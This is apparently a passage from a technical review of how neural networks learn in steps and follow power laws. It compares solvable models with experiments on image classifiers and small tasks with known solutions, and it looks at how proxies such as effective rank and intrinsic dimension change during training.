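A step in the loss is visible if the gap before the next one is long compared with the time the step takes. On a logarithmic time axis, the curves of all skills have the same shape, and a lower frequency only shifts the curve to the right. If every skill starts at a thousandth of its target strength, each takes 1.9 times as long to reach 90% of its target as to reach 10%. With a = 1, skill 2 takes four times as long to learn as skill 1, so the two steps are clearly separate. But skill 101 takes only 2% longer than skill 100, and when skill 100 is halfway to its target, 34 skills (numbers 88 to 121) are between 10%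 and 90% of theirs. The loss therefore has visible steps early in training and becomes smooth later, even though each skill is still learned just as abruptly.

*Deep linear networks* behave similarly. They have several layers of weights with no nonlinear function between them, so the whole network computes a linear function. Their training is still nonlinear, because that function depends on the product of the layers. Each mode pairs a direction in the input with a direction in the output, and its strength is a product of weights, like the strength of a skill. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Neural Quadratic Forms* that exact analyses of these networks show the loss staying nearly flat, dropping as the network learns one mode, and then flattening again.

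Ziyin and colleagues argue that many other architectures learn in steps for the same reason. A layer is a sum of interchangeable units, such as neurons or attention heads, and swapping two units does not change the function. They prove that if the weights start near zero, the leading term in the layer's output is quadratic in the weights for all the common architectures they examine. Growth from a small start is therefore self-reinforcing in all of them. For data that meet some further conditions, each mode's strength follows an S-shaped curve and takes off around the time

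t_k ≈ (1/ζ_k) · ln(1/ε)

where ζ_k is the mode's growth rate and ε is the scale of the initial strengths. For two modes with growth rates 1 and 0.5, the formula gives times of 4.6 and 9.2 if ε is 0.01, and 13.8 and 27.6 if ε is one millionth. The gap between them triples, but each rise takes as long as before, so the plateau between the steps becomes much longer. Starting from smaller weights thus makes the steps look sharper without changing what the network learns or in what order.

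Training divides into stages, one for each mode, when a network has a few well-separated modes. With many overlapping modes, training obeys the same equation, but there is no natural place to draw a boundary between stages.

In simulations, the approximation followed the original networks almost exactly when the initial weights were small, but visibly departed from them when the weights were 20 times larger. It also leaves out much of what makes a transformer useful. At this order, an attention head only averages its inputs, because the weights that determine where it attends matter only in higher-order terms.

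Suitably timed steps can add up to any falling curve, so a power law requires further assumptions. Ziyin and colleagues assume that the modes' growth rates and their contributions to the loss both fall as powers of k. If both fall as k^(−(a+1)), the loss exponent is a/(a+1), the same as in the parity model. They confirmed this prediction on a small network whose inputs had this structure built in, but an ordinary network given the raw input showed no power law.

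The loss can follow a power law even when the number of learned skills does not. Suppose each skill comes up half as often as the one before it. Learning times then double from skill to skill, so each doubling of the training time adds one skill, and the count grows only logarithmically. The total frequency of the skills not yet learned also halves with each skill learned, so the loss falls as 1/t. Inferring how fast the count grows therefore requires knowing when individual skills are learned, which is why measurements on single tokens are useful in language models.

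### Why a count of modes and a measure of dimension can disagree

Suppose each mode a network learns adds one direction to its representations, the k-th direction has variance k^(−2), and unlearned modes have no variance. The effective rank and participation ratio then follow from their definitions. The values below are an original calculation for illustration, not a published result. The times come from the parity model with a = 1.

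| Training time | Modes learned | Effective rank | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| No limit | No limit | 5.1 | 2.5 |

As the number of modes grows from ten to infinity, the effective rank rises only from about 3.4 to 5.1, and the participation ratio from 2.2 to 2.5. Each added mode has so little variance that even infinitely many of them barely change the first few modes' shares of the total variance.

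The number of acquired modes grows with an exponent of 0.5 throughout. The effective rank grows with an exponent of about 0.07 between times 100 and 10,000, and about 0.01 between times 10,000 and 1,000,000. A researcher who plotted only the effective rank would see it level off and might conclude that a stage of training had ended, although the number of acquired modes was still growing with the same exponent.

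Both measures can grow without limit if the variances fall more slowly. The threshold is a spectral exponent of 1, above which both stay bounded however many modes the network learns. If the variances fall as k^(−0.75), the effective rank eventually grows in proportion to the number of modes K, but the participation ratio grows only as the square root of K. With K growing as t^(1/2), the growth exponents would be 1/2 for the effective rank and 1/4 for the participation ratio. Comparing the measured growth exponent of one measure with the predicted exponent of another, or of the number of modes, therefore requires knowing the spectrum.

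### A solvable model of the spectrum

The calculation above assumes that a direction has no variance before the network learns it and a fixed variance afterwards. In a real network, random initial weights already pass on every direction of the input, and training changes their variances. In *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, Nakamuta and Teramae (2026) solve this process exactly for a two-layer linear network.

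The network learns to imitate a *teacher*, a fixed linear function that supplies the correct outputs. The variances of the input along its principal directions are λ_k ∝ k^(−α). The teacher passes on direction k with a squared strength μ_k ∝ k^(−β). The solution requires several idealisations:

- The input and the teacher have the same principal directions, in the same order.
- The hidden layer is infinitely wide, while the input and output have the same finite number of dimensions.
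- The training data are unlimited.
- Training follows the gradient of the squared error continuously, without discrete steps or noise.

Under these assumptions, each direction evolves independently. The formula is shortest if only the first layer learns, a case that Nakamuta and Teramae solve as a warm-up. The variance of the hidden representations along direction k is then

ρ_k(t) = σ²·λ_k + (λ_k·μ_k / r) · (1 − e^(−r·λ_k·t))²

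where σ² is the variance of the initial first-layer weights and r is a constant. The first term is a copy of the input's spectrum that the random initial weights pass on. The second term is the part that learning adds.

The slope of the spectrum on a log-log plot can vary with rank, so Nakamuta and Teramae define a local spectral exponent at each rank and time. At the start, only the inherited term matters and the exponent is α, as in the input. Early in learning, the factor in brackets is close to r·λ_k·t. Squaring it contributes two factors of λ_k, so the learned term is proportional to λ_k³·μ_k and its exponent is 3α + β. Strong directions have larger learned terms both because they start with more variance and because they learn faster. Once a direction has been learned, the factor in brackets is 1, so the difference in speed no longer matters and the exponent falls to α + β.

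The next table shows how the exponent at one rank changes for α = β = 1. The values are again original calculations from the paper's formula for the local exponent, and they assume that the learned term at that rank ends up 10,000 times as large as the inherited one.

| Time (in units of the direction's own learning time, 1/(r·λ_k)) | Local spectral exponent |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.03 |
| 0.01 | 2.49 |
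| 0.1 | 3.87 |
| 1 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 2.07 |
| 10 | 2.00 |

When both layers learn, the exponent again rises from α towards 3α + β, but its final value depends on the rank. In directions where the teacher is weak, learning still changes mainly the first layer, and the exponent settles at α + β. In directions where the teacher is strong, both layers change substantially, so the variance that the first layer adds grows only with the square root of μ_k, and the exponent settles at α + β/2.

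With α = β = 1, the exponent goes from 1 to nearly 4, and then to 2 or 1.5. If a spectrum followed a single power law, its first direction would have 10 times the variance of its tenth at an exponent of 1, 10,000 times at 4, 100 times at 2, and about 32 times at 1.5.

Different parts of the spectrum are at different points of this sequence because the network learns strong directions first. If only the first layer learns, the number of learned directions grows as t^(1/α), again a power law. Far enough out in the spectrum, the learned term stays smaller than the inherited one, and the exponent remains α. At the end of training, the exponent in the example can therefore be 1.5 for the strongest directions, 2 for weaker ones and 1 in the far tail.

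A larger spectral exponent means lower complexity, so complexity at any given rank falls steeply and then partly recovers. If 512 directions followed a single power law, the effective rank would be about 117 at an exponent of 1, 17 at 1.5 and 5 at 2. The actual decline would be smaller, because the tail of the spectrum keeps its original slope. Even so, effective rank can fall while the number of learned modes rises. In the earlier calculation, effective rank rose slightly because the unlearned modes started with no variance.

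A fall followed by a rise resembles the collapse and expansion that Li and colleagues measured in language models, but the resemblance is at most suggestive. Nakamuta and Teramae did not fit their model to those measurements, and at a fixed rank the model has no counterpart to the later contraction. It does show that a proxy can fall and then rise without any change in the learning process. A researcher who tracked the slope at one rank might report three stages, with exponents near 1, 4 and 2, although every direction obeys one smooth equation throughout.

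### Lazy learning and feature learning

These changes occur only if training alters the representations substantially, which theorists call *feature learning*, or the rich regime. In the *lazy regime*, the weights move so little that the representations stay close to their random starting point, and the network fits the data by combining many tiny weight changes. Zhao defines the difference using the tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the network's outputs for any two inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The kernel stays close to its initial value in the lazy regime, but changes to match the task better in the rich regime.

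In the model of Nakamuta and Teramae, the regime depends on the size of the initial weights and on a constant that divides the network's output. If this constant is small, tiny changes in the weights are enough to produce the right output. The learned part of the spectrum then doesn't overtake the inherited part at any rank, and the exponent stays close to α even though the network learns the teacher's function completely.

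A network can therefore have a power law in its loss and almost no change in the complexity of its representations. With α = β = 1, each direction's error decays exponentially in the lazy regime, at a rate proportional to λ_k. Summing over many directions gives a loss that falls as 1/t, while the spectral exponent stays at 1. (This too is a calculation from the model's equations, not a result that Nakamuta and Teramae report.)

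The paper also tests whether the exponent changes in a nonlinear network. The network had 512 inputs, 8,192 hidden ReLU neurons and 512 outputs, and was trained on 4,096 examples with α = β = 1. In the feature-learning regime, the exponent moved from α = 1 to α + β = 2 over a limited range of ranks, starting with the strongest directions. In the lazy regime, it stayed at 1. The paper does not report the intermediate peak of 3α + β for this network.

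The test extends only slightly beyond the theory. The teacher was still linear, and the input still had the assumed power-law spectrum. Nakamuta and Teramae measured the neurons' weighted sums before the ReLU was applied, so the results show how nonlinearity affects the course of training but not how it reshapes the activations passed to the next layer. They leave real data and large models to future work.

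The theory assumes that the network has at least as many outputs as inputs, because otherwise the spectrum cannot change over a wide range of ranks. Nakamuta and Teramae consider this assumption natural for language models and for autoencoders, which reconstruct their own input. Experiments often use image classifiers, however, and one with ten classes has far fewer outputs than inputs, so the theory suggests that learning would reshape only a few of its directions.

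### Power laws that do not rest on the data's spectrum

In all the models described so far, the power law in training time comes from a power law in the data, such as in the frequencies of skills or the variances of the input. In other theories, it comes from the architecture, the loss function, or degenerate critical points, where the loss surface is unusually flat.

*Superposition* means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares networks with and without it. The inputs have 1,024 features, and feature i is active with a frequency proportional to i^(−c). A teacher multiplies each feature by i^(−b), and a student network learns to reproduce the result. If the student has a dimension for every feature, it learns them in order of frequency,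 and the loss falls as a power law with exponent (c + 2b − 1)/c. With b = 0 and c = a + 1, the exponent is a/(a+1), as in the parity model.

Chen and colleagues then compressed the features into as few as 128 dimensions and gave the student a bias and an output ReLU to suppress interference. Midway through training, the loss exponent was close to 1 for all the values of b and c they tried. Without superposition, the exponent for c = 1.1 and b = 0 is about 0.09, so reducing the loss tenfold takes about 100 billion times as many steps, compared with ten times as many at an exponent of 1.

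They attribute the difference to the order in which features are learned. Without superposition, the student learns the features in order down the list. With superposition, random overlaps mix the features, and the loss on all of them falls in parallel. The exponent of 1, however, was fitted to simulations rather than derived. Their linear analysis gives reasons why learning is faster and more uniform, but it doesn't explain the exponent, which appears only with the bias and the ReLU. Late in training, the loss stops following this law because the student runs out of dimensions.

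Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, find a different cause in the last step of a language model. The model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In text, the next token is often nearly certain, so the correct distribution has a sharp peak. To match it, the model needs large differences between logits, but the gradient that enlarges these differences weakens as the model gets closer to the correct distribution.

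Their derivation takes a student whose weights already point in the right direction and only need to grow. Let s be the standard deviation of its logits. Once s is large, but still much smaller than the teacher's, the loss is proportional to 1/s and its gradient to 1/s². The logits therefore grow at a rate proportional to 1/s², which means that s³ grows in proportion to time. It follows that s ∝ τ^(1/3) and

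loss ∝ τ^(−1/3)

where τ is the learning rate added up over all steps, which is proportional to the number of steps only if the learning rate is constant. A thousandfold increase in τ reduces the loss to a tenth. The law does not hold at the beginning of training, when the logits are small, or at the end, when the student has nearly matched the teacher.

Liu and colleagues also examined checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo, another family of openly released language models. They subtracted a constant from each model's loss to account for the loss that further training cannot remove, and found exponents close to 1/3 in the later part of training. The choice of constant strongly affects the exponent. They suggest that an influential earlier study found an exponent of only 0.095 because it implicitly set the constant to zero, whereas a later study that included it found 0.28. The logits support the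 theory only partly. In the Pythia models, their spread at first grew with an exponent close to 1/3, but then stopped growing while the loss kept following the same law. Liu and colleagues attribute this later improvement to changes in the direction of the weights, which their derivation does not cover.

Both results concern the loss rather than the complexity of the representations, and neither gives a growth exponent for any proxy for that complexity. In the superposition model, a fixed random projection compresses the features, so the compressed representation is the same at every training step. In the derivation for peaked distributions, all logits grow by a common factor, which doesn't change their effective rank or participation ratio.

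A loss exponent is therefore a poor guide to complexity. The softmax theory predicts an exponent of 1/3 when only the size of the logits grows. The parity model predicts the same exponent for a = 0.5, where the number of skills grows as t^(2/3).

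## Experiments on image classifiers

In 2020, Janik and Witaszczyk reported a power law that, unlike those of the solvable models, comes from measurements on an ordinary network, an image classifier they trained from scratch. The complexity they describe rises during training. Later experiments on image classifiers mostly measured other quantities, several of which fall.

### The power law in ResNet-56

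ResNet-56 is a 56-layer convolutional network, which means it applies the same neurons at every position in an image. Janik and Witaszczyk trained it mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Every run lasted 100 epochs (passes through the training data). The learning rate started at 0.1, and they cut it tenfold at epoch 80 and again at epoch 90. They ran each task five times with different random initial weights.

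For easier tasks, the researchers added colour to three sets of greyscale images: MNIST (handwritten digits), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and FashionMNIST (clothes). To make these harder, they cut the images into squares, which they shuffled and rotated in the same way for every image. They also gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, so the network could only memorise the labels.

After training, the topmost block of layers had a higher effective dimension and switching entropy on harder tasks. Neurons in this block were on for about half of the inputs on every task, so the extra entropy came from neurons switching more independently. The normalised total correlation, which measures how strongly the neurons depend on each other, fell throughout training. Janik and Witaszczyk fitted it with A/n^a, where n is the number of epochs. The last column of the table follows from their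 exponents.

| Task | Exponent a | Factor by which the fitted correlation falls |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured KMNIST | 0.07 | 1.4 (epochs 1 to 100) |
| CIFAR-10, half the learning rate | 0.16 | 2.1 (epochs 1 to 100) |
| Coloured FashionMNIST | 0.22 | 2.8 (epochs 1 to 100) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.24 | 3.0 (epochs 1 to 100) |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 1.52 | 2.9 (epochs 40 to 80) |

They call the scaling very clear for any one dataset, but add that the exponent depends on the dataset and the learning rate.

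### How well the data support a power law

Many different curves can fit a decline as slight as the one on coloured KMNIST. If the correlation instead fell by an equal amount with each tenfold increase in epochs, and ended at the same value, it would differ from the power law by only 1.3% at epoch 10. Fitting a power law also assumes that the correlation is heading towards zero. If it were approaching half its epoch-1 value, an exponent twice as large (0.15) would give the same correlation at epoch 10 and one only 3% higher at epoch 100.

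The evidence from CIFAR-10 is better, because the logarithmic alternative would lie 16% above the power law at epoch 10, a gap that five runs might well reveal. But the range is still short, and it leaves out the start of training. With 50,000 training images and 128 images per step, one epoch takes about 390 steps, and the first epoch takes up more than half of the run on a logarithmic axis of steps.

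With random labels, the fit covers a single doubling of training time. If the correlation is 1 at epoch 40 and falls by the fitted factor by epoch 80, then at epoch 60 it would be 0.54 under the power law, 0.59 under exponential decay and 0.67 under a linear decline. Distinguishing the power law from exponential decay therefore requires precise measurements. The exponent of 1.52 also depends on the epoch from which training time is counted. The trend in these networks changed only around epoch 30, and if time were counted from there, the exponent for the same decline would be about 0.65. The contrast between 1.52 and 0.24 is thus weak evidence that memorisation follows a steeper power law.

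Halving the learning rate lowered the CIFAR-10 exponent from 0.24 to 0.16, which a pure change of speed cannot explain. If the network simply took twice as many epochs to reach each point, n would become n/2 in the formula, and

A/(n/2)^a = 2^a · A/n^a

If the learning rate affected only the speed of learning, the constant would change but the exponent would not. The learning rate may also affect the course of learning, or the curve may not be an exact power law and the slower run covered a flatter part of it. The difference could also be noise, since Janik and Witaszczyk list the exponents without error bars.

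The learning-rate cuts make the end of the curve harder to interpret. The learning rate summed over the steps of the last 20 epochs is about 1.4% of the sum for the first 80, so a quantity that depended on this sum would flatten after epoch 80. The entropy estimate also makes the total correlation too low, because with unlimited data it gives an upper bound on the joint entropy. If this error grew or shrank during training, it would change the slope of the curve.

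Even if the power law is exact, it describes how the correlation falls, and it does not imply that complexity grows as a power law. The joint entropy of a layer is the sum of its neurons' separate entropies multiplied by 1 minus the normalised total correlation. Suppose the separate entropies stay constant and the correlation at epoch n is 0.6·n^(−0.24), where 0.6 is an arbitrary starting value. The joint entropy is then 40% of the sum at epoch 1, 65% at epoch 10 and 80% at epoch 100. Its growth exponent drops from 0.21 between epochs 1 and 10 to 0.09 between epochs 10 and 100, so under these assumptions the complexity levels off.

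In smaller networks, complexity did level off. In 2019, Hanin and Rolnick counted the regions of input space in which a small, fully connected network is linear, and found that the number levels off during training. Janik and Witaszczyk repeated their setup on MNIST with networks of widths 20 and 40, measuring switching entropy instead of counting regions. The normalised entropy also levelled off, at about 0.37 for both widths. Because the two measures are closely related, this result supports using entropy in place of region counts more than it provides independent evidence about the law of growth.

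### Two stages and a sudden dip

Janik and Witaszczyk plotted the switching entropy of ResNet-56 against its effective dimension during training and divided the resulting path into two stages. On the ordinary tasks, the path turned early, at an epoch that varied with the dataset and the random initial weights. With random labels, it turned only around epoch 30. They did not change the learning rate before epoch 80, so their schedule cannot have caused the turn. The turn is unlikely to be an accident of one run because it recurred across datasets and initial weights, but a smooth curve can also turn at different times, so this does not establish that the two stages are distinct.

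They found a more abrupt change in a *highway network*, in which each layer has learned gates that let part of its input through unchanged. The network had 11 layers of 28 neurons. Around epoch 7, the effective dimension of its layers dipped and recovered at almost the same time, and the test loss and accuracy changed abruptly at about that point. In networks of other widths and depths, the dips in different layers were less synchronised.

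Janik and Witaszczyk found no such dip in ResNet-56, but they may have measured too rarely to detect one. They had trained the highway networks at learning rates of roughly 0.000001 to 0.0001 because the dip would otherwise have ended almost instantly, within the first epoch. ResNet-56 started at a learning rate of 0.1, so a dip could have ended before the first measurement. They did find one in a small convolutional network trained at a very low learning rate.

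The drop in the loss makes the dip a better candidate for a stage boundary than the turn in the ResNet path. But the dip still doesn't prove that the network began a different kind of learning, since complexity also falls and partly recovers in Nakamuta and Teramae's model, where the kind of learning doesn't change.

### Expansion and compression

Another measure falls in the same architecture on the same images. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) follows ResNets of 20 to 110 layers, including ResNet-56, on CIFAR-10, and finds that the effective rank of their features drops sharply after a short initial period. To calculate this effective rank, the paper multiplies each eigenvalue by the squared size of the weights and by a bound on how strongly later layers amplify changes, then counts the directions for which the result exceeds a threshold, rather than taking the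 exponential of an entropy.

Such a count depends on the absolute size of the activations. If the eigenvalues are 100, 10 and 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the count is 3. Dividing all the eigenvalues by 10 lowers the count to 2 but leaves the entropy-based effective rank unchanged. The variance of ResNet-56's activations could therefore spread more evenly, as Janik and Witaszczyk found, while fewer directions stay above the threshold. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* also combines the counts into a measure of complexity, which it uses to bound how much worse a network does on new images than on its training images. After training, this complexity was 8.8 million for ResNet-20 and 2.6 million for ResNet-110, which has over six times as many weights.

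Measurements of intrinsic dimension add to the disagreement, partly because "expansion" and "compression" can refer to depth or to time. In *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019) describe two phases across the depth of a trained network, where early layers raise the dimension and late layers lower it. They also compared networks before and after training, and found that in a network for FashionMNIST, training raised the dimension in early layers and lowered it in late ones.

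In a ResNet for CIFAR-10, the result depended on the scale of the measurement. Recanatesi and colleagues again found that the dimension rose slightly in early layers and fell clearly in late ones when they used distances between nearest neighbours. When they used longer distances, measured along chains of neighbours, it rose in every layer. They suggest that the untrained network extracts mostly local features, and that training makes this information visible at larger scales. They measured the dimension only at the start and end of training, so the results don't show whether it changed gradually or peaked in between.

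They also offer a mechanism for compression. Each training step uses only a sample of the images, so the weight updates are noisy. Recanatesi and colleagues model this by adding noise of variance σ² to the output weights of a two-layer network. On average, the noise adds a penalty to the loss:

average loss = original loss + σ² × (sum of squared hidden activations)

Activity that has no effect on the output does not reduce the original loss but still adds to the penalty, so training removes it. In a seven-layer network trained on FashionMNIST, injecting extra noise into the weights produced stronger compression. By contrast, doubling the width of the layers in the main FashionMNIST network barely changed the dimension. If the noise affects the final dimension, a setting such as the learning rate may affect that dimension as well as the speed of training.

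*Low-dimensional intrinsic dimension reveals a phase transition in gradient-based learning* (2024) tracks the dimension during training and reports that it first expands and then contracts, across many architectures, optimisers and datasets. The rise and fall matched changes in the critical sample ratio, which reflects how many inputs lie so close to a decision boundary that a small change alters the predicted class. Finding the pattern in so many settings is good evidence that the estimates rise and fall. Any curve that does so has a turning point, though, and calling it a phase transition requires evidence that the change is abrupt. The paper also finds that the spectral exponent predicted robustness to small input changes well only at the end of training, so a relation that holds among finished networks may fail at earlier checkpoints.

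Estimates of intrinsic dimension may be misleading. Schulte proves that the true intrinsic dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next if each layer is a *Lipschitz* map, which means it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Most common layers satisfy this condition. Yet the usual estimates still increase in early layers, even for a ResNet-34 measured on one class of photographs at a time. The expansion that Recanatesi and colleagues found across layers therefore cannot be an increase in the true dimension.

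Schulte's theorem implies that no layer's representations can have a higher dimension than the input. It compares layers within one network, not checkpoints, so it doesn't rule out every increase during training. But if the random starting network preserved the input's dimension, training could only maintain or lower it, and any initial increase in the estimate would have to come from the estimator. The estimate could still reflect something real about the representations, such as how the points cluster.

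In a much larger experiment, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) estimates the intrinsic dimension of a 152-layer ResNet at seven points over 90 epochs of training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The largest changes again came early, in the first 13 epochs. The learning rate was first cut at epoch 30, too late to have caused this slowdown. But early change alone does not indicate a separate stage, because a quantity that changed by the same amount each time the epoch number doubled, starting from epoch 1, would complete 57% of its change by epoch 13.

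### Measures that use the labels

Ehrlich and colleagues tracked their own measure of complexity, the number of neurons one must read together to learn something about an image's label. They trained 20 small networks on MNIST for 100,000 epochs and 10 larger ones on CIFAR-10 for 10,000. The measure fell during training on both tasks and was lower in later layers. In the CIFAR-10 networks, it stayed roughly level until about epoch 10, then declined towards its minimum of 1.

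The output format could have produced this decline, because an MNIST network normally has one output neuron per digit, and this code has a complexity of 1. Ehrlich and colleagues therefore also trained networks to output the digits in binary, which has a complexity of 1.46. The complexity of the hidden layers rose briefly after about 10 epochs and then fell below 1.46, so it was evidently not just matching the complexity of the required output.

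The decline depends on how one divides up the information. Under an alternative decomposition, complexity fell only in the first epochs and then fluctuated at a fairly high level. A local estimate of intrinsic dimension, which ignores the labels, rose at first and then fell. Ehrlich and colleagues' curves span five orders of magnitude in epochs, a better range for testing a power law than Janik and Witaszczyk had, but they describe the direction of the curves and do not fit a power law.

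*Complexity of Representations in Deep Learning* (Ho, 2022) uses a simpler measure, the error rate of a classifier that gives each image the label of its nearest neighbour in the layer's representation. A high error rate means that the classes are still mixed together. In LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, trained on MNIST for 15 epochs, the error fell from layer to layer and from epoch to epoch. Most of the improvement during training came in the final layers. The error on test images stopped falling after the first few epochs, while the classes continued to separate on the training images. These results come from a single random seed.

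Ho also added dropout layers, which randomly switch off activations during training, and found that the error rose sharply across each one. But Ho describes measuring the network in evaluation mode, where a standard dropout layer passes its input through unchanged. The rises therefore suggest that dropout was still active. If so, they reflect noise in the measurement rather than a property of the learned representation.

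### Random and corrupted labels

A network can fit randomly labelled images only by memorising the labels. Three of the five networks that Janik and Witaszczyk trained on random labels did so, reaching training accuracies between 94% and 99%. The other two had reached only 24% and 34% after 100 epochs. In the topmost layers, the successful networks had the highest entropy and effective dimension of all the tasks plotted, and the failed ones had the lowest. All five had trained for the same time on the same images, so the high effective dimension must have come with successful memorisation and not merely with more training.

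The comparison with correctly labelled images is harder to interpret. When they used random labels, Janik and Witaszczyk also turned off weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, and took their measurements on training images instead of test images. Either change could affect the curves.

When Ehrlich and colleagues shuffled the MNIST labels, the number of neurons needed together to read a label reached a pronounced peak around epoch 200, just as training accuracy rose. It later fell on training images but stayed much higher on test images. They had also shuffled the test labels, which the network could not learn. Any information its activations carried about those labels was presumably coincidental, so it is unsurprising that reading it took several neurons. The fall on training images is more informative, because it suggests that the networks first memorised labels in complicated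 combinations of neurons and later made them easier to read.

In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) find another rise and fall when only some of the labels are wrong. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet on CIFAR-100. At each epoch, they computed the effective rank of the last layer's gradients, using one gradient per training example. In a typical ResNet-18 run with half of the labels corrupted, the effective rank peaked at epoch 40 and then declined. The average peak effective rank ranged from 28.9 with no labels corrupted to 97.1 with 60% corrupted.

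Their derivation shows that extra variance raises the effective rank only when the direction that receives it holds a share of the total smaller than 1 divided by the current effective rank. At a rank of 50, for example, the share must be below 2%. Wrong labels push the gradients into such weak directions because each wrong label conflicts with the patterns shared by other images. Bathula and Joshi tested this by removing one example at a time at the peak. About 95% of the 100 examples that contributed most to the rank had corrupted labels, compared with half of all examples. Correctly labelled images that were difficult for the network contributed far less, so difficulty alone does not explain the effect.

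However, the result is about gradients rather than representations. Each gradient is the product of the image's representation and the network's prediction error. The errors change as the network fits the wrong labels, so the effective rank of the gradients could fall even if the representations stayed the same. Bathula and Joshi therefore provide strong evidence of a memorisation period, but not of a rise and fall in representational complexity.

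### The reach of small image experiments

All these interventions require retraining a network, so a researcher with only one published training run cannot tell whether the turn in a curve moves with the random seed or disappears when the labels change. Small networks also allow graded tests. Bathula and Joshi, for example, compared five levels of label corruption with clean labels, and the peak rose at every step. *Training Deep Visual Networks Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (2026) describes another kind of control, in which nine models from four architecture families train on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Repeating the same change of task in every architecture helps separate the effect of task difficulty from that of network design.

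An image classifier needs to keep only the information that separates its classes. Janik and Witaszczyk attribute the drop in complexity in the last layers of ResNet-56 to the network having only ten outputs. Measured by switching entropy, the drop was much smaller on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so its last layers may compress their representations far less.

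These networks also train on each image many times, 100 in the ResNet-56 runs and 100,000 in the MNIST runs of Ehrlich and colleagues. Late changes in their representations may come from memorising individual images, as the gap between training and test images in Ho's experiment suggests. Language models usually train on their text only once or a few times, so a late contraction may have a different cause in an image classifier than in a language model, even if the two curves have the same shape.

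## Experiments on small tasks with a known solution

For a few small artificial tasks, researchers can work out a correct representation in advance. They can then measure how far a network is from it at each checkpoint, and check what value a proxy for complexity takes when the structure is known exactly. Experiments on image classifiers can show that representations change, but not whether they approach a correct form, because nobody knows the ideal representation of a photograph.

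### Beliefs about a hidden state

Farrugia-Roberts trained his networks on a *hidden Markov model* with three hidden states. At each step, the process may jump to another state and emits a symbol, A, B or C, with probabilities that depend on the jump. The best possible predictor uses only the symbols to calculate a probability for each hidden state, such as 80%, 15% and 5%, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every symbol. The three probabilities, together called a belief, add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs that can arise form a fractal pattern. Each sequence has ten symbols, so a network can receive only 29,524 different histories, and one can calculate the correct belief for each.

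His linear readout, called a *linear probe*, estimates each of the three probabilities as a weighted sum of the last layer's activations. He measured its mean squared error on 1,024 sequences he hadn't used to fit it. As the error fell, the fractal became sharper in the probe's reconstructions. The later upturn in the 100-million-step run can't have come from overfitting a fixed training set, because every batch was newly generated.

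He suggests that the network converges to a representation close to the ideal one but not identical to it, because a transformer of finite size cannot express the exact beliefs. Let γ(n) be the network's representation after n steps, α the representation it converges to, and β = α + δ the ideal. Suppose the squared distance to α follows an exact power law:

‖γ(n) − α‖² = A·n^(−E)

The squared distance to the ideal, which is what the probe error reflects, is then

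‖γ(n) − β‖² = A·n^(−E) − 2(γ(n) − α)·δ + ‖δ‖²

Early in training, the first term dominates and the error follows the power law. At the end, only ‖δ‖² remains and the error is constant. In between, the network may pass close to the ideal on its way to α, and if it does, the error dips. The next table is an original illustration with A = E = 1. In it, the network moves in a straight line through the ideal, which is 0.01 from α.

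| Step | Squared distance to the endpoint α | Squared distance to the ideal β |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0081 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00047 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.000047 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000081 |

The last column falls, rises and approaches 0.0001, although the network follows one power law throughout. Between steps 100 and 1,000 its slope on a log-log plot is about −1.24 instead of −1, so measuring the distance to the wrong endpoint can also distort the exponent. (In more than one dimension, the network would normally miss the ideal by some distance, and the error would not reach zero.)

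Farrugia-Roberts worked out this account at about 50 million steps, after he had seen the error rise, and used it to predict correctly that the curve would begin to flatten. But when he assumed a constant angle between δ and the remaining path and fitted the other constants, the formula did not match the measured curve, so the approach to α may not be a strict power law. He claims only that the improvement was smooth and roughly followed a power law over the first 30 million steps or so, possibly in several regimes. The end of the loss curve is also hard to fit, because the excess loss on the held-out sequences occasionally dropped below zero, which a logarithmic axis cannot show. A network's loss can be lower than the ideal predictor's by chance on a fixed set of sequences, though not on average.

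Probe error and complexity can vary independently. Beliefs in a triangle vary in only two directions, so a layer that encoded nothing else would have an effective rank of at most 2, however precisely it encoded them. Counting directions therefore doesn't measure the detail that the fractal gains during training. Adding a hundred directions unrelated to the beliefs could greatly raise the effective rank without affecting the probe error.

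### Modular addition and grokking

In modular addition, the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number p. With p = 97, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13. Researchers train the network on some of the p² possible pairs and test it on the rest. These networks often *grok*, meaning that they generalise only long after they have memorised the training pairs.

A known solution places the numbers around a circle, with n at the angle 2πkn/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, and the circle takes care of the remainder. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet work through an exact version for neurons that square their input, in *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026). If x and y are the angles of the two numbers,

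(cos x + cos y)² − (cos x − cos y)² = 4·cos x·cos y

Subtracting the corresponding expression for sines leaves 4·cos(x + y), which depends only on the sum. The construction needs eight neurons per frequency, or 184 for all 23 frequencies when p = 47. Trained networks reached 90% test accuracy with about 31 neurons, so training evidently produces a version that needs fewer neurons.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) offers an intuitive explanation for the delay. The network becomes more complex as it memorises, until weight decay balances the benefit of memorising more. A general solution can reach the same training loss with smaller weights. As the network gets closer to this solution, a "cleanup phase" removes the weights used for memorising.

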